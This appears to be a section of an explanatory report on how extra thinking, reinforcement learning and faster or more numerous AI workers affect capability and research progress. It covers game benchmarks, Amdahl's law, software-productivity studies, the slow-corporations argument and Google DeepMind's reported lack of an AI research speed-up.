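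The theorem also stops applying when the model can use an outside source. On another set of questions, longer thinking raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% with a search tool but didn't raise it without one. A verifier is also an outside source. If a website uses a stranger's birthday as a password and allows unlimited tries, a program with no information about the person will get in within 365 tries, because each rejection rules out one date.

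### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or reliability

The formula for repeated attempts has led to a dispute about reinforcement learning, the training on problems with checkable solutions that produced today's reasoning models. If the original model solved a problem once in a hundred tries and the trained model solves it half the time, the training may have made an existing ability more reliable without adding a new one.

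Yang Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning by giving them many attempts at each problem. The trained versions did better on one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given dozens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights was about nine points ahead of its trained version after 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had mostly made the models favour solutions they could already find, and had made them less likely to find others.

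For example, suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Training raises its success rate on the first to 80% but lowers it on the second to zero, so its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5% to 40%. Given 100 attempts at each problem, the original model has a 99.4% chance of solving each at least once, while the trained model solves only the first.

A right answer after hundreds of attempts may be luck. In the American competition that many of these studies use, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, the trained model they studied stayed ahead of the original even with very many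 attempts. However, another language model judged the reasoning, and it may have made mistakes.

Another objection is that the training was too short or too narrow. In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer, on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that the original model had failed on every attempt. The training added much less on tasks where the original model was already strong, which is closer to what Yue and colleagues found. The OMEGA experiments described earlier also support Yue's finding, since reinforcement learning left small models with scores near zero on most problems that needed a new method.

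All of these studies used models far smaller than today's leading ones, and none can prove that an original model's chance of success was exactly zero. An original model that never solved a puzzle in 256 attempts might have solved it within 10,000. The dispute is therefore partly about how many attempts to allow before concluding that a model can't do something.

If we count only what a model can do with a practical amount of computation, greater reliability can give it a new ability. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and a model chooses the right one 10% of the time at each. Its chance of finding the whole proof is one in 10²⁰, so no practical number of attempts would produce it. If training raises the chance at each step to 90%, the model finds the proof 12% of the time, even though it could already take every step before training. Reinforcement learning couldn't begin with this proof, because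 there would be no successful attempts to learn from. It would first have to make the steps more reliable on shorter problems.

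## What speed is worth when the rest of the world keeps its own pace

A faster system can think more before a deadline or act sooner, and in some work acting sooner matters more than the quality of each decision. In other work, speed helps little because the system spends most of its time waiting for an experiment, a delivery or somebody's approval.

### Games that don't wait

In the strategy game StarCraft II, players gather resources, construct buildings and fight all at once, and the game continues while they think. *AI Alignment via Slow Substrates* (Leong, 2024) used the game to test the effect of slowing a model down without changing what it knew. Software described the state of the game in text, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 replied with a list of orders. Leong added delays to the replies and had the model play ten games at each speed against the game's "very easy" built-in opponent.

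| Response time compared with normal | 1× | 2× | 3× | 4× | 5× | 6× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per reply | 6.2 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 24.6 | 30.8 | 36.9 |
| Wins out of 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

In earlier research, the game paused for each reply, and GPT-3.5 won 11 of 20 games against a much stronger opponent. When Leong let the game run without pausing in those matches, the model won none.

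A fall from ten wins to none is far too large to be chance. But ten games per setting are too few to tell where the decline begins, since a player with a 75% chance of winning each game will still win all ten about 6% of the time. Doubling the response time made no visible difference, which suggests a player mainly needs to reply before the situation has changed much. We can't tell whether replies faster than six seconds would have helped, because the model was already winning every game.

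A commenter on Leong's post pointed out that GPT-3.5 had never learned to play slowly. A slow player that knew its limits would build defences that fire automatically and concentrate on long-term strategy. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates how much a delay necessarily hurts performance.

Models several generations newer than GPT-3.5 have similar trouble. *LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) tested three recent models on 36 tasks in League of Legends, a team battle game that also keeps running while players think. A typical task is to buy a particular item within seven minutes. Experienced human players completed all 36. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine at low reasoning effort, taking 7.5 seconds per reply, and six at high effort, taking 16.7 seconds. The models tried each task only once per setting, so a difference of three tasks could be luck, but none of the three models did better at high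 effort.

Replying quickly wasn't enough either. DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash took only 2.8 seconds per reply at low effort, yet completed two tasks. (A limit of 100 replies per task may have held it back a little, since it used about 90 on average.)

How much speed matters depends on how much else the game demands. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025), agents in the fighting game Street Fighter consistently beat opponents that took 25% longer to reply. Street Fighter needs little strategy, so small models could play it well if they answered in time. Faster models had a less consistent advantage in *Orak* (2025). When StarCraft II ran in real time against an easy opponent, only GPT-4o kept the perfect score it had achieved with pauses. It took 27 seconds per step, more than GPT-4o-mini's 20 but much less than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 99. In a two-player battle game in *OmniGameArena* (2026), GPT-5.5 had the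 highest average win rate, although it took about 16 seconds per decision, compared with 4 to 7 for its rivals.

A system can also divide the work between a slow planner and a fast controller. *JEV-Star* (2026) did this in StarCraft II, with GPT-6 as the planner. The pair won all four completed games against opponents that didn't cheat, including two against the strongest of these. The controller alone reached the 20-minute limit without a win. Four games are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that a slow model can win a fast game if something quicker handles the urgent decisions.

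### Amdahl's law

Most jobs include steps that faster thinking can't speed up. Suppose a job takes ten working days, eight spent thinking and two spent waiting for laboratory tests. If the thinking becomes a thousand times faster, those eight days shrink to about four minutes, but the tests still take two days, so the whole job is only about five times faster.

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. If a share p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

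1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

With p = 0.8 and s = 1,000, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.2 + 0.0008), or 4.98. Even infinitely fast thinking would raise it only to 5.

| Share of the job that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

For most of these jobs, a tenfold speed-up already gives much of the benefit. In the ten-day job, a further thousandfold speed-up would save another four minutes, while halving the test time would save a day.

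The share of a project's time spent thinking varies widely between fields. The two magnesium trials from 1996 each lasted 12 weeks. If designing and analysing such a trial takes another four weeks, a researcher who could do that work instantly would finish in 12 weeks instead of 16. A mathematician has almost nothing to wait for, and the same was true of Claude when it wrote 16 million tokens while developing the 3SUM algorithm.

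Amdahl's formula may be too pessimistic, because a faster worker need not go through the same steps as before. A fast thinker has time to plan the tests more carefully. If it does ten times as much thinking about the ten-day job, at a thousand times the speed, the thinking takes 0.08 days. If the extra planning makes half the tests unnecessary, the whole job takes 1.08 days, which is about nine times faster instead of five. How many tests careful thought can replace depends on the field and on the thinker's ability.

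### Writing software and releasing it

Programming is a good place to look for these effects because AI systems have made one part of the job much faster and software companies keep detailed records of the rest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier.

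Developers with every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, produced about 17 times as many lines of code. Their commits (recorded bundles of changes) rose by 180%. But the number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases (versions packaged for users) by only 30%.

We can use Amdahl's law to estimate what share of the work on a release was writing code. If writing code became 17 times faster and nothing else changed, a 30% rise in releases implies that writing had taken about a quarter of the time. This estimate is rough because AI tools may write more lines than a task needs, and a release may now contain more than it used to. Demirer and colleagues also studied public code and couldn't measure its quality directly.

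The gains shrank further once the software reached the public. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the extra apps may be poor or that people may need more time to find them, but they can't separate these explanations with their data.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened between writing code and releasing it at one company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that a colleague normally reviews before it joins the main code. By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44.3 a month, up from 21.2. Because the company also had more active developers, its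 total rose to 3.1 times the earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

The company dealt with the queue mostly by having AI tools review the code. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also left written comments less often. They commented on 39% of all pull requests before and 21% after, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half.

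This is partly good news for fast systems, because the slowest stage can sometimes be automated too. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed. But counting reversals misses many faults, especially those that take a long time to appear, and the company had favourable conditions, including unlimited AI budgets. Other companies face the same choice. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a debate between those who see human review as the bottleneck and those who want people accountable at every step. One company, StrongDM, tells its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

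He and colleagues are also cautious about attributing the whole doubling to AI. By comparing developers with their coworkers in the same month, they estimate that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The remaining growth occurred among all developers at the same time, so it could reflect better models or something unrelated.

### Faster workers and more workers

AI companies can speed up a project by running each model faster or by running more copies. Adding copies is less efficient because they have to divide the work, share results and avoid doing the same thing twice. Economists often represent this loss with an exponent. If n times as many workers produce n^0.4 times as much, ten times the workers produce about 2.5 times the output, and 50 times the workers produce about five times the output. Matching workers who are ten times faster would take about 316 times as many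 at the original speed.

The figure of 0.4 comes from a discussion among AI forecasters. One of them called it about the harshest penalty he had heard of and thought it came from studies of software engineering. For AI systems, it is an assumption rather than a measurement. Copies of a model can share code and notes without months of training, which should reduce the penalty, but they are also more alike than human colleagues, which could increase it.

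An exponent also implies that enough workers can achieve any rate of progress. With an exponent of 0.4, a million times as many workers would produce about 250 times the output. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, argues that this can't be right for research. A second factory doubles the number of robots a company makes, but a second research team that writes the same paper adds almost nothing. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of designing, building and testing.

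Trammell proposes that research at any moment has a ceiling on how many workers it can use. What he calls parallelization technology, such as simulators that let engineers test many designs at once or software that coordinates teams of agents, raises the ceiling. The effect of automating research then depends on how quickly the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the supply of automated researchers, it never holds them back, and the usual forecasts of explosive progress are unaffected.
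- If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it only keeps up with ordinary steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Making each researcher faster avoids some of these limits, because one researcher working 50 times faster doesn't have to coordinate with 49 others. But experiments also contain steps that must happen in order, and a training run doesn't finish sooner because the researcher waiting for it thinks faster. Trammell accepts that automated researchers might also become more capable or more varied than people, which would help in ways the number of workers doesn't measure.

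### The slow-corporations argument

Nobody has yet run a laboratory staffed by researchers 50 times faster than people. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) suggest judging what such a laboratory could do by imagining a slowdown instead. They describe three AI companies with the same total amount of computing, measured in years of running one H100 chip.

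| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | A leading AI company after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp stands for a company whose 200,000 AI researchers each think 50 times faster than a person, so that a calendar year gives them 50 years to work. The argument goes roughly like this:

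1. SlowCorp would achieve much less than NormalCorp. NormalCorp could probably match its progress in a tenth of a year or less.
2. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp.
3. So AutomatedCorp would make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp.

Greenblatt and Lifland's best guess is 20 times. They had the first step multiply staff by 5 and the second by 50, to allow for coordination getting harder. With an exponent of 0.7 for the first step and 0.3 for the second, each increase is worth a factor of a little over three.

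They also imagine aliens who are 50 times slower than people and no better at research than our median researcher. To these aliens, a company like NormalCorp would be as astonishing as an automated company is to us. Unless we have a specific reason to think people already work at the speed beyond which going faster stops helping, we should expect to gain as much from moving to an automated company as the aliens should expect to gain from moving to one like NormalCorp.

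The argument depends mostly on its second premise, and Greenblatt and Lifland consider an objection to that premise. A farm would grow far less wheat with a hundredth of its usual water, but hardly any more with a hundred times the usual amount, because it would run out of land. Similarly, a hundred times the research labour might produce hardly any more progress without more computing.

We can make this precise with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25 for AI output and human effort in software. Suppose the same figure applied to labour L and computing C in AI research, with equal weights and both starting at 1. Output would be

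(½L⁻³ + ½C⁻³)^(−1/3).

Making labour 50 times slower would cut output to about a fortieth, while making it 50 times faster would raise output by only 26%. With an elasticity of 1, the slowdown would divide output by about seven and the speedup would multiply it by the same factor. So someone could accept that SlowCorp would be hopeless and still expect little from AutomatedCorp.

Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that labour and computing are such poor substitutes. They say the computing available for AI research grew more than ten-millionfold in about 12 years, and the added computing kept being useful. A commenter replied that progress may depend on the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, which grew far less because each experiment became larger. Another added that developers test new methods near full scale because many ideas that work on small models fail on large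 ones. The response was that companies could aim for smaller models and run more experiments, and that several old ideas, including the transformer design behind today's language models, still work after enormous increases in scale.

The first premise is also open to doubt. SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher but only one week to use them, which is less time than a normal training run takes. One commenter argued that SlowCorp would struggle mainly because today's methods suit today's ratio of people to chips. If SlowCorp had always worked this way, it would have automated its experiments long ago and might not be so far behind. AutomatedCorp can't expect a gain as large as SlowCorp's loss, because moving away from the usual ratio in either direction creates problems.

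The factor of ten depends on an elasticity that is still very uncertain, though these objections don't show that AutomatedCorp would be slow. The estimate of 0.25 comes from work other than AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity for AI research itself, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, but got very different values depending on how they specified their model.

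### Google DeepMind's account of its own progress

AI companies now use their models heavily in their own research, so a speed-up might already be visible. Google DeepMind looked for one, as described in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It found no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. The company's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more computing and organisational investment.

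About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. If those changes took people as long as before and the other 12% took no human time, coding would be only about 14% faster. The actual gain could be much larger, since steering a change may take minutes when writing it would have taken days. But coding is only part of AI research, so the steady index isn't surprising.

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to improve their successors. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, called this a significant factor in the company's stronger position in a Financial Times interview in late November, and also linked it to the faster pace of the company's releases (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*).

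Both statements can be true. AI could be doing much of the work behind each new model while progress stays steady, if improvements are also getting harder to find. A company can also release models more often without making more progress each year. Kavukcuoglu had a commercial reason to stress AI's contribution in the interview, while a company has some reason to play it down in a safety report.

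More figures of this kind may not end the disagreement. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports no consensus on whether automating AI research will make progress accelerate or level off, partly because each side interprets the same data through its own assumptions about how research works. Trammell suggests an experiment that would at least narrow the dispute. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and a fixed time to work on it. The results would show at what point extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, and how far that point moves with better coordination software.
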